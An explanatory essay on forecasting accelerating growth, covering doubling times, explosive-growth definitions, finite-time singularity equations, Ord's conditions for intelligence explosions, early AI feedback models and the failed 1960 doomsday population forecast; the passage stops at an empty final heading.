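# Forecasting when growth rates rise very quickly: the limits of models that assume smooth acceleration

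## Growth rates, doubling times and what a smooth forecast assumes

Long-range forecasts of an economy or a technology depend mostly on how fast it grows. A quantity's growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year or some other stated period. Its doubling time is how long it would take to double at its current growth rate. Dividing 70 by the annual growth rate in percent gives roughly the doubling time in years. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one that grows by 7% doubles in about ten.

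When the growth rate stays the same year after year, growth is exponential. People often use the word to mean "very fast", but speed has nothing to do with it: a savings account at 1% grows exponentially. The mark of exponential growth is that the doubling time never changes. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies instead of adding, the path is a straight line. Moore's law is the famous quick example. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the 1970s to the 2010s, which the economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, converts into 35% a year. (The rule of 70 assumes continuous compounding, so it drifts at high speeds. A quantity that doubles in two years is in fact 41% larger after one.)

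Growth is superexponential when the growth rate keeps rising past any fixed level, so that each doubling eventually takes less time than the one before. This is a stricter condition than "growth is speeding up". An economy whose growth rate rises from 2% to 4% over thirty years and then stays there has sped up, but its growth from then on is exponential at the higher rate. Some superexponential equations give an infinite value on a definite date, but not all do. S-shaped growth looks exponential at first, and then the growth rate falls as the quantity nears a ceiling. For example, growth in the share of households with a telephone must slow before the share reaches 100%. The lower part of an S-curve looks much like the start of an exponential curve, so early data are little help in estimating the ceiling.

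"Explosive growth" usually refers to how fast output grows, not to whether growth is accelerating. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set the threshold at 30% a year for gross world product, the total output of all countries. That is about ten times the present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, used a stricter definition, under which world output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes some recoveries from disasters. If output fell from 100 to 60 and then rose to 90 within a year, it would have grown by 50% but would still be below its earlier peak. Steady growth of 35% a year would be explosive even though it is exponential and the rate isn't rising. In the historical series that Davidson uses, world growth accelerated throughout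 the several thousand years it took to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but it stayed far below the explosive threshold. Some economists, however, reserve "explosive" for growth rates that rise without bound.

### The 2% record

Standard forecasts extend the growth record of the United States, where real GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for about 150 years. Real GDP is the total output of an economy with the effect of price changes removed by an index formula. At 2% a year, output per person rises almost twentyfold in 150 years. Jones plots the series on a logarithmic scale and finds that a straight line fits it remarkably well. Output per person was above the line in some decades and below it in others, and it fell visibly during the Great Depression, but it returned to the trend. Economists use the United States to represent the "frontier", the countries with the most advanced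 technology, but Davidson notes that the trend is less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole.

This steadiness is surprising given how much technology changed over the period. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, quotes Jones's list of the period's inventions, from the internal combustion engine and antibiotics to the transistor and the internet. Apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate. The post also imagines a forecaster in 1970 learning that computing power was about to become 100 million times cheaper. Many forecasters would surely have predicted an economy changed beyond recognition, and their growth forecasts would have been badly wrong, and less accurate than a simple extension of the past trend.

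The simple forecast's record deserves some respect, but it is less clear that we should trust it for the next fifty years, and Jones himself is cautious. He breaks down the 2% growth rate since the 1950s into its sources. Rising education contributed about 0.5 percentage points, the growing share of resources devoted to research about 0.7, a larger share of people in work 0.2, and a better match of talent to jobs 0.3. Only the remaining 0.3 came from population growth, which in his theory is the one source that can last, because more people means more people looking for ideas. The other sources must eventually run out, since time in school, for example, cannot rise forever. If the accounting is roughly right, growth followed a straight line because these sources happened to add up to a steady total, and no law requires that to continue.

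The record is also short by historical standards, and it began with a structural break, a change in the process behind the data that makes parameters estimated earlier no longer apply. Davidson describes what is probably the largest such break in economic history. On his account, growth sped up for thousands of years because more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Higher output no longer led to more people, and within a few decades growth at the frontier stopped accelerating. Even the best possible curve fitted to past output in 1880 would have wrongly predicted further acceleration, because the earlier output figures did not show the cause of the change. This account depends on one family of growth theories and on very uncertain figures for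 early centuries. Still, anyone who treats 150 years of steady growth as proof that breaks do not happen has to explain why growth accelerated before then and why it stopped accelerating.

### One equation, fixed parameters

Most long-range forecasters avoid the problem by leaving technology unexplained. Davidson reviewed papers that project world output to 2100 and found that most treated technology as exogenous, meaning that the forecasters chose its path outside the model, typically as growth at a constant rate. They also took the size of the workforce from outside the model, often from United Nations projections. Capital is the only input determined inside the model, and it has diminishing returns: each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers and the state of technology stay fixed. In the long run, output per person therefore grows at whatever rate the forecaster assumed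 for technology, such as 2% a year.

A forecaster can instead let the growth rate rise. Under smooth acceleration, it rises gradually according to one equation with fixed parameters, so the forecaster can estimate the future path from past data. This assumes that the equation has the right form, that parameters estimated from decades of slow growth stay fixed while everything else changes, and that the equation holds at growth rates no economist has observed in a large economy. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they warn against much confidence in that figure, partly because anyone who forecasts explosive growth is using economic models outside the range where data have tested them. There is plenty of data on growth at 2%, so a steady forecast avoids that problem, but it depends just as heavily on the process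 staying the same.

Suppose an economy starts at a size of 1 and grows by 3% in the first year, and its growth rate then doubles every year. A forecaster expects it to keep growing by 3% a year.

| Year | Growth in that year | Doubling time at that rate | Size at year's end | Size under steady 3% | Actual size ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 23.4 years | 1.030 | 1.030 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6% | 11.9 years | 1.092 | 1.061 | 1.03 |
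| 3 | 12% | 6.1 years | 1.223 | 1.093 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 24% | 3.2 years | 1.516 | 1.126 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 48% | 1.8 years | 2.244 | 1.159 | 1.94 |
| 6 | 96% | 1.0 years | 4.398 | 1.194 | 3.68 |

After two years the economy is only 3% larger than the forecast. People would notice a year of 6% growth, but they would have ordinary explanations for it, such as a rebound from a recession. The 3% gap can also be mistaken for a data revision, because statistical offices correct their figures for years afterwards and occasionally widen the definition of output, which changes the measured size of the whole economy. The third year's 12% growth is harder to explain in these ways, but by the time statisticians publish that figure, the economy is already in its fourth year and growing at 24%. After six years it is 4.40 times its starting size, compared with 1.19 times in the forecast, and almost two thirds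 of the increase came in the sixth year.

At the end of year two, the forecaster could not have identified the pattern, because the only data were two growth rates, 3% and 6%. If the 6% was a fluke and growth returns to 3%, the economy reaches 1.23 times its starting size after six years. If growth stays at 6%, it reaches 1.38 times. If growth rises by three percentage points every year (3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18), it reaches 1.81 times, and if growth doubles every year, 4.40 times. All four rules fit the first two years perfectly. The example is a case of smooth acceleration, described by one equation with two parameters, the starting rate and the yearly doubling of that rate. Anyone who knew the equation could forecast year six exactly, but two years of data are not enough to work out which equation applies.

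### Why AI raises the question

Interest in such examples comes mostly from AI. The argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

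In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems that are better at designing AI need not speed up progress, because each further improvement may be harder to find or the work may have to wait for computing power, data or other inputs. The outcome depends on how strongly a gain in capability speeds up the next gain while outside inputs stay fixed. If a 1% improvement in the technology raises the yearly flow of further improvements by less than 1%, the growth rate falls toward zero. If it raises the flow by exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it raises the flow by more than 1%, the growth rate rises as the technology improves, and the acceleration sustains itself for as long as the effect stays above 1%. Their rough calculation puts present AI below this threshold, though they think the feedback is getting stronger.

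The process is usually called recursive self-improvement, but the meaning of the term varies. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the terms that writers have used since Good, including many that were never used again after they were coined. In the broadest sense, recursive self-improvement covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that this could apply to almost any technology in history. In the narrowest sense, the technology must have fully automated its own improvement. AI already meets the broad definition in several ways. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) list systems that revise their own outputs, adapt the software around them while in use, train on data they generated, and increasingly carry out AI research.

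None of this requires a program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a process that AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure can carry out together, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A laboratory can hand more and more of its work to AI without meeting that condition, so a rising share of AI in research is not by itself evidence of lasting feedback.

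Even the broad sense is a problem for forecasters, because nearly all the data behind the 2% trend come from a time when people did the research and their number did not respond to research progress within a few years. The number of AI systems might respond that quickly. Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop that broke around 1880, with AI systems in place of the extra people: more ideas lead to more output, then more AI systems, then more ideas. That would be an upward structural break. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, grants that an acceleration is "distinctly possible" but expects "weak links" (necessary tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output however fast the others improve) to slow it. His 2023 paper also raised the possibility that AI is just the next big invention the economy needs to keep growing at 2%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in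 *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

A smooth forecast can fail at several points in that step. The forecaster may have the wrong curve, just as three of the four rules for 3 and 6 were wrong. Or the curve may fit research but not the economy, because production needs inputs that an equation for ideas leaves out. In the example, the economy produces nearly twice as much in its sixth year as in its fifth. The power stations and chip factories for that output must have been built with the savings and materials of a much smaller economy. People also have to adjust. At 3% growth an economy doubles in 23 years, about half a working life, while at 96% it doubles in about a year, less time than it takes to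 train an electrician.

Measured growth also depends on how output is calculated. Statisticians compute real GDP by comparing prices and quantities across years, but a product that did not exist in the first year has no price for that year. Erdil and Besiroglu address this by defining output as what statistical agencies would report if they worked under conditions at least as good as today's in rich countries, included new products, and sampled often enough. An agency that kept collecting prices at its current intervals could publish a quite different growth rate for the same economy.

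## Growth equations that reach infinity on a fixed date

A forecaster who wants growth to speed up has to say how. Most models use one short equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and k is a positive constant that scales that rate. The power r is the returns parameter. A 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by about r%. Cunningham and colleagues describe the threshold r = 1. Economists derive r from assumptions about researchers and ideas, but the equation behaves the same way wherever r comes from.

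To solve it, put everything that contains A on one side, A^(−r) dA = k dt, and add up both sides from the starting level A₀. For any r other than 1 this gives

A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt

When r is below 1, A rises as a power of time. With r = ½, for example, A grows roughly with the square of time. Technology keeps improving for ever, but its growth rate, kA^(r−1), falls toward zero. When r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially as A₀e^(kt), with a constant growth rate k.

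When r is above 1, the right-hand side shrinks as time passes, and it reaches zero at

t* = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1))

The left-hand side is now A raised to a negative power, which approaches zero only as A grows without limit. So t* is a finite-time singularity, a date at which the equation gives an infinite value. This growth is hyperbolic because A follows a power of 1/(t* − t). The growth rate at any moment is 1/((r − 1)(t* − t)), so r and the current growth rate determine the time left. With r = 2, the time left is 33 years at 3% annual growth and about three years and four months at 30%.

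Growth reaches infinity in a finite time when each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. With r = 2, a starting level of 1 and k = 0.03, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2, and infinitely many doublings fit into 33.3 years. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and the total is still finite. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) worked through the case where k and the starting level are both 1. He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, which puts the infinite value at t = n. An exponent of 2 therefore gives t = 1, and an exponent of 1.01 gives t = 100. The date moves later as the exponent falls towards 1, but it stays finite until the exponent reaches 1.

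### What early data show about r

A great deal therefore depends on a number that is very hard to measure. All four paths in the table start at 1 with a k of 0.03, so they all begin with growth of 3% a year.

| r | Level after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Growth rate in year 10 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.82 | 2.46 | 3.0% | never |
| 1.2 | 1.36 | 1.89 | 2.70 | 3.2% | year 167 |
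| 1.5 | 1.38 | 2.04 | 3.31 | 3.5% | year 67 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 2.50 | 10.0 | 4.3% | year 33 |

After ten years, the exponential path, which never reaches infinity, and the path that reaches it in year 167 differ by less than 1%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. Even the path with r = 1.5 is only 2.5% above the exponential, and this comparison assumes that the forecaster knows k exactly and sees no recessions. In practice the forecaster has to estimate k from the same ten years, and steady growth of 3.25% would bring the economy to 1.38, the same level as r = 1.5. Growth rates would eventually distinguish the two explanations, but a rise from 3.0% to 3.5% over a decade is about the size of a good business cycle. By year 30 the r = 2 path is unmistakably different from exponential growth, but it reaches infinity only three years later.

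Even if the forecaster knows that r is exactly 2, a small error in the starting growth rate shifts the forecast date. If the forecaster uses 2.91% instead of the true 3%, the forecast singularity comes one year late, in year 34.3.

| Year | True level | Forecast level | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 1% |
| 20 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 4% |
| 30 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 21% |
| 32 | 25 | 14.7 | 41% |
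| 33 | 100 | 25.8 | 74% |

For a small error in t*, the percentage error in the level is roughly the error in the date divided by the product of (r − 1) and the time left, so it grows without bound as the date approaches. Hyperbolic models are therefore better at estimating when a quantity will pass some level than at estimating its level on a given day. The forecaster predicts that the quantity will reach 100 in year 34.0, and it does so in year 33.0. The dates are accurate only if r is right, and using an r of 1.5 instead of 2 moves the singularity by 33 years.

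### Superexponential growth without an infinite date

With the power-law equation, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result comes from the choice of equation, so a rising growth rate does not by itself mean that a quantity will reach infinity at a finite time.

He replaces kA^r with an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A). If progress at level A runs at f(A) per unit of time, then a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) units of time. Add up these small amounts of time from the starting level to infinity:

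t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A reaches infinity on a fixed date if the total time it needs to pass through every level is finite, and never does otherwise. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires that f(A), the speed at which A grows, stay above zero at every level, because otherwise growth stops at some finite level. Superexponential growth is a weaker condition, since it requires only that the growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually pass every fixed level.

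The equation dA/dt = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm and A starts at a value A₀ above 1, produces superexponential growth that stays finite on every date. The growth rate is log A, which keeps rising as A rises. But the time needed to reach level A increases with log(log A), which has no upper limit, so A would take infinitely long to reach infinity. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, a double exponential. Starting from 2, A is 6.6 at t = 1, about 168 at t = 2 and 1.1 million at t = 3, and it passes 10^100 before t = 6.

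The zone between exponential growth and growth that reaches a singularity is narrow. Moravec had already found that squaring the log factor in a closely related equation brings the singularity back, while extra factors such as log(log A) make growth still faster without causing one. Ord can think of a case that would produce A log A, in which A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the log of A because they learn a little from one another's work. He concedes that any tendency for ideas to become harder to find, or for researchers to duplicate each other's work, could easily push growth out of the zone. He says the zone would be of only minor interest if the mathematics ended there.

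### Early equations for computers that speed up research

Computer scientists were writing down such feedback equations decades before economists applied theirs to AI, and they disagreed about the infinity from the start.

The earliest of these models is by Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the spending on artificial researchers. Then dc/dt = Rx, because money times computing power per dollar gives new researchers. The growth rate of x is proportional to c, at a rate such that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years. Together the two assumptions give

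dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R, with a = 0.1733

When c is large, the c² term dominates and this equation approximates the power-law equation with r = 2. An R of 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, would buy research capacity equal to that of the whole human community. Solomonoff estimated that c would become infinite in about 4.6 years with R = 1, 11 years with a tenth of that spending, and 21.5 years with a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore delays the infinite value by only about 17 years, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

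Solomonoff did not believe that growth would reach infinity. He wrote that such results usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and he thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, because this had required a radically new technology every so often. He made the more modest claim that, with R = 0.1, the community would become at least 100 times larger within the 11 years. Even this requires the equation to hold almost until the date it reaches infinity, because the community reaches ten times its starting size only about 14 months before that date, and 100 times only about six weeks before it.

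In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) models computer speed V as the exponential of "world knowledge" W, so each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed. If people add to W at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to V, then V = −1/t, which becomes infinite at t = 0. In the version Moravec considered most realistic, steady human work and computer work add together, giving V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1). This also becomes infinite at t = 0, but long before then it is almost the same as the plain exponential e^t. If V doubles every two years at first, then just under nine years before it becomes infinite, it is only about 5% above the Moore's law trend, and its growth rate is only about 5% higher than it was at first.

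Moravec then decided that the link between knowledge and speed was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. When he weakened the link by making speed proportional to knowledge, growth became exponential. When he made speed proportional to the square of knowledge instead, the singularity returned. He justified the square by supposing that both the speed of each computer and the number of computers rise in proportion to knowledge.

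The equations of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist most associated with the word "singularity", do not contain one. In *SingularityisNear Appendix*, knowledge grows in proportion to the speed of computing times the resources that people devote to it. Speed is proportional to knowledge, while the resources grow exponentially by themselves. The growth rate of knowledge then rises exponentially, and knowledge follows a double exponential, which is finite on every date. The weak point is the fixed schedule for resources. Sandberg (2009) objects in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that it isn't clear why a society that knows far more should not also have more to spend on computing. If knowledge raised the resources at all, the equations would behave much like a power law with r above 1 and reach infinity on a fixed date. In a later exchange with Moravec, which Sandberg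 quotes, Kurzweil ruled out faster growth mainly because infinite information seemed so unlikely. That is a good reason to doubt that any equation holds all the way to t*, but it doesn't help forecasters choose between equations for the next ten years.

### How long one turn of the loop takes

These equations are all continuous, so any gain in A speeds up progress at once. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train, test and deploy a model before that model can help build its successor. The generation time is the length of one such cycle, and Ord's main contribution is to show how much depends on it.

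For dA/dt = 0.5A², with A starting at 1, the formula for t* gives an infinite value at t = 2 years. If the same rule is applied once a year instead, A rises each year by half of its square, giving 1, 1.5, 2.6, 6.1 and 24.5 in years 0 to 4. It reaches 324 in year 5 and about 53,000 in year 6. This growth is superexponential, but A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of steps fit before any given date and each step adds a finite amount. Shorter steps bring the two versions closer. With two steps a year, each adding a quarter of A², the value after two years is 3.7 instead of 2.6, but A can become infinite only if the gains compound infinitely many times.

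A loop with a fixed generation time stays finite at every date, however large the gain on each turn. So does a loop that gets faster but never takes less than some minimum time per turn, even if the minimum is one second. A loop can reach infinity on a fixed date only if its generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough for infinitely many turns to fit before that date. If the turns take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total time grows without limit, so only finitely many fit before any date. If they take ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, their total time is 1, so infinitely many are over by t = 1.

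Ord's theorem combines this with a condition on the gains. A has a singularity if, and only if, both of these are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, because infinitely many turns then fit into a finite time.
- The gains in A add up to an infinite total. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many turns happen before any given date. If the second fails, A stays below some ceiling no matter how many turns there are. If both hold, all the turns finish by a fixed date, and A exceeds every level by then.

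Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for narrowly missing the other. Ord compares two loops. In the first, each turn multiplies A by 2^A, but the nth turn takes 1/n units of time, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth turn adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01 units of time, and that small change in the exponent is enough to produce a singularity. If both loops start with A at 1, each has made four turns after about 2.1 units of time. By then A has passed 10^600 in the first loop and reached about 3 in the second, which doesn't get to infinity until roughly 100 units of time after the start. So whether a model has a singularity is sometimes a very poor guide to how fast it grows over the period forecasters care about.

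Some loops would shorten their own generation time. In Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's idea, computing speed doubles in two years, the AI researchers who design the chips then work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4). This version satisfies both conditions, so it still reaches infinity at a finite time when growth happens in discrete steps. As Ord says, though, it ignores the growing amounts of labour and capital that Moore's law has required, and it also ignores the time it takes to get a new generation of chips into production.

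A falling doubling time is evidence that growth is accelerating, but not that the generation time is getting shorter. If each turn of a yearly loop multiplies A by more than the last, the doubling time can fall toward zero while the generation time stays at one year.

### Where the acceleration would probably stop

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI development take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. An AI agent can take seconds to rewrite its own scaffold, the software around the model that organises its work. But the fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and they soon run out of improvements to make if everything else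 stays the same.

Suppose each turn of the loop improves A by 20%, the first turn takes twelve months, and each later turn is 10% shorter than the one before. With no minimum turn length, infinitely many turns fit into ten years, and A becomes infinite at the end of year ten. Now suppose that no turn can take less than a month. The first 24 turns are unaffected. They take a little over nine years and raise A to about 80 times its starting level. After that, each turn takes a month, and A grows at a constant rate of nearly ninefold a year. At the end of year ten, A is about 410 times its starting level.

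Ord describes one plausible path for an intelligence explosion as a whole. At first people do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each turn of the research loop takes less time, so the growth rate rises and growth is superexponential for a while. Once AI does all the research and the loop is about as short as it can get, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, A levels off near a ceiling, as in an S-curve. That ceiling could be the limit of what intelligence can do, or it could come much earlier because of the type of chip, the type of algorithm or a lack of suitable training data. This path assumes that each turn of the loop improves A by a constant percentage. If each turn added only a constant amount, growth would be linear once the loop reached its minimum length.

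A hyperbola fitted during the second phase could match the data very well and still be wrong about everything after that phase. The growth rate rises from one steady level to another, and the rise slows toward the end, but someone observing midway sees only a rate that keeps increasing.

### What a model with a singularity can be good for

Economists have often treated an infinite value as sufficient reason to reject a model. Sandberg discusses a paper in which an equation for knowledge is acceptable only if knowledge never becomes infinite on a future date and never starts from zero on a past one. For dA/dt = kA^r, the first requirement rules out every r above 1 and the second every r below 1, so only exponential growth (r = 1) remains. This argument assumes that the same equation holds for all time, which Sandberg sees no reason to demand of a rough model of a complicated process. Physicists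 use theories of gravity that give infinite values in places, and they take the infinities as a sign of where the theory stops applying.

Ord defends these models in much the same way. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, leaving aside measures that can do so harmlessly. The claim is that a hyperbola may fit better than an exponential over a useful range. That range can cover a large technological change in a short time. In the example with r = 2, A reaches 10 when 3.3 years remain before the date at which it becomes infinite, 100 when four months remain and 1,000 when twelve days remain. A model that worked up to 100 would have correctly described a hundredfold improvement and explained why it kept speeding up.

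This is a reasonable defence, but it gives up the date, which is what made these models famous. A forecaster who uses one also needs some idea of where it will fail, and the early data are unlikely to show that, just as they are unlikely to show the ceiling of an S-curve. The generation time gives a rough upper limit on how long the continuous equation can hold, because the equation can't be right once it has A doubling in less time than one turn of the loop takes. In the same example, if a turn takes three months, that happens when A is about 67, six months before the predicted date, and the equation will have started to predict growth that is too fast well before then.

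On Ord's analysis, measurements can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way unless the forecaster makes strong assumptions about the form of the equation. The blow-up condition concerns the whole range from the present level to infinity, and any set of measurements covers only part of it. Two processes could both follow r = 2 until A reaches 1,000, after which one continues and the other turns exponential. Their measurements below 1,000 would be identical, but only the first would have a singularity. A process could also have r = 0.9 over the whole measured range and r = 1.1 above it, and so reach a singularity that the measurements gave no sign of. Ord also gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, A would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date, although many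 readers of the economic models would take the growth for hyperbolic.

Ord still counts an r above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 as evidence against it, but he considers this evidence weaker than it appears. It also helps to know whether r is rising or falling, and how much further the generation time could shrink. The last question seems the most promising, since a laboratory knows how long its own projects take, and Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times. Even this may fail near the borderline, because very small differences decide the outcome and the available measures of AI ability are noisy.

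For many purposes, the borderline doesn't matter much. Ord ends with the case in which AI makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else. If progress would have followed A(t) with human researchers alone, it now follows A(10t). An exponential path stays exponential, with no singularity and no further acceleration after the initial jump, but each year brings a decade's worth of progress, which Ord considers fast enough to be dangerous.

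## Forecasts fitted to accelerating data and how they fared

Forecasters have fitted accelerating curves to data since at least 1960. The best-known examples are forecasts of world population, world output and, more recently, the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The result is clearest for population, because the date on which the fitted curve reaches infinity has passed.

### World population

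Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In most species, crowding brings more competition, so growth slows as numbers rise. The authors, who worked in a department of electrical engineering, argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so its growth rate may rise with its size. They let the data decide how strongly, and the growth rate came out almost exactly proportional to population. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, that means an r of about 2.01. The solution is

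N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November 2026 was both a Friday and von Foerster's 115th birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, interviewed for the occasion, called the exact day a joke. The paper itself gives a margin of 5.5 years on either side.

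The curve misses the 24 estimates by about 7% on average, which is good for figures that go back two thousand years. The paper also expresses confidence in the extrapolation. It calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Its own extrapolation extends only 4% beyond the last observation, so the paper gives an expected error of no more than about ten years.

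That 4% is a share of calendar time, which is a poor guide to how far a hyperbola has been extrapolated. The paper's chart shows the years left before doomsday on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the record runs from 2,027 years left to 69, a factor of 29. Going from 69 years left to one covers a factor of 69, so most of the curve up to one year before doomsday lay outside the data.

The table compares the formula with actual population, rounded from World Bank and United Nations estimates.

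| Start of year | Formula | Actual | Formula ÷ actual | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 0.9 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion | 0.9 | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 1.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 3.4 | 14% |

The margin of error is too small to explain the forecast's error. If the predicted date of infinite population is moved 5.5 years later and the other numbers stay the same, the formula still gives about 15 billion people for 2020.

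For three decades, though, the formula did well. The public health expert Harold Dorn had predicted in 1962 that it would set a record for "the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to a *Science* news report reprinted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). But the economist Javier Birchenall notes, in an essay described in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), that the formula was more accurate than the standard projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. Umpleby titled a 1987 note in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still had population above the formula's curve in 1994, halfway to the 2026 date. The historian Alan MacEachern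 told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993.

World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, while von Foerster's formula gives only 1.6% for that year. The actual rate then fell as the formula's rate kept rising, and by the late 1970s the actual rate was lower. But by then the population was about 10% larger than the formula predicted, and it stayed above the prediction until the 1990s. A check of population levels alone would therefore have made the forecast look good for thirty years after the growth rate peaked. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), Cohen says that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

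### Why population left the curve

Fertility fell as incomes rose. IBTimes UK lists the changes that came with it: easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities. Rich countries had already been through this change, which Davidson dates to around 1880, so the evidence of a break was eighty years old in 1960. The break didn't show in the world population total because death rates were falling quickly in poorer countries where birth rates were still high.

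Falling death rates can raise population growth only for a while, because the growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, and the death rate can't go below zero. Around 1960 there were roughly 35 births a year for every thousand people, so even if nobody had died, population could have grown by only about 3.5% a year. The formula's growth rate passes that level at the end of the 1990s, and from then on birth rates would have to rise quickly to match it. For 2010 the formula gives a growth rate of 5.9% a year. At that rate, population would grow more than fourfold in a 25-year generation, which would take eight or nine children per woman, all surviving to adulthood.

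Some demographers made a version of this point at the time, objecting, according to Slashdot, that the doubling time can't drop below the nine months of a pregnancy. That is correct, but under the formula each doubling takes about half the time left before the date, so a nine-month doubling comes only about a year and a half before the end, with some 120 billion people alive. (The paper prints 0.445 of the time left, but its own equation gives 0.50.) The birth-rate limit applies decades sooner, and a forecaster could have worked it out in 1960 without a theory of why families choose to have fewer children.

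In their defence, von Foerster and colleagues had said only what would happen if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They replied to critics in 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". They also wanted this pattern of growth to end, and their original paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate by about half. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), though Cohen attributes the fall to people choosing to have fewer children.

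The defence is fair up to a point, but many readers ignored the "if". SciTechDaily describes textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography that cited the equation at face value into the 1980s. The paper also went beyond a conditional statement, concluding "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations because it had done so for a hundred generations.

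### Fitting the curve again with later data

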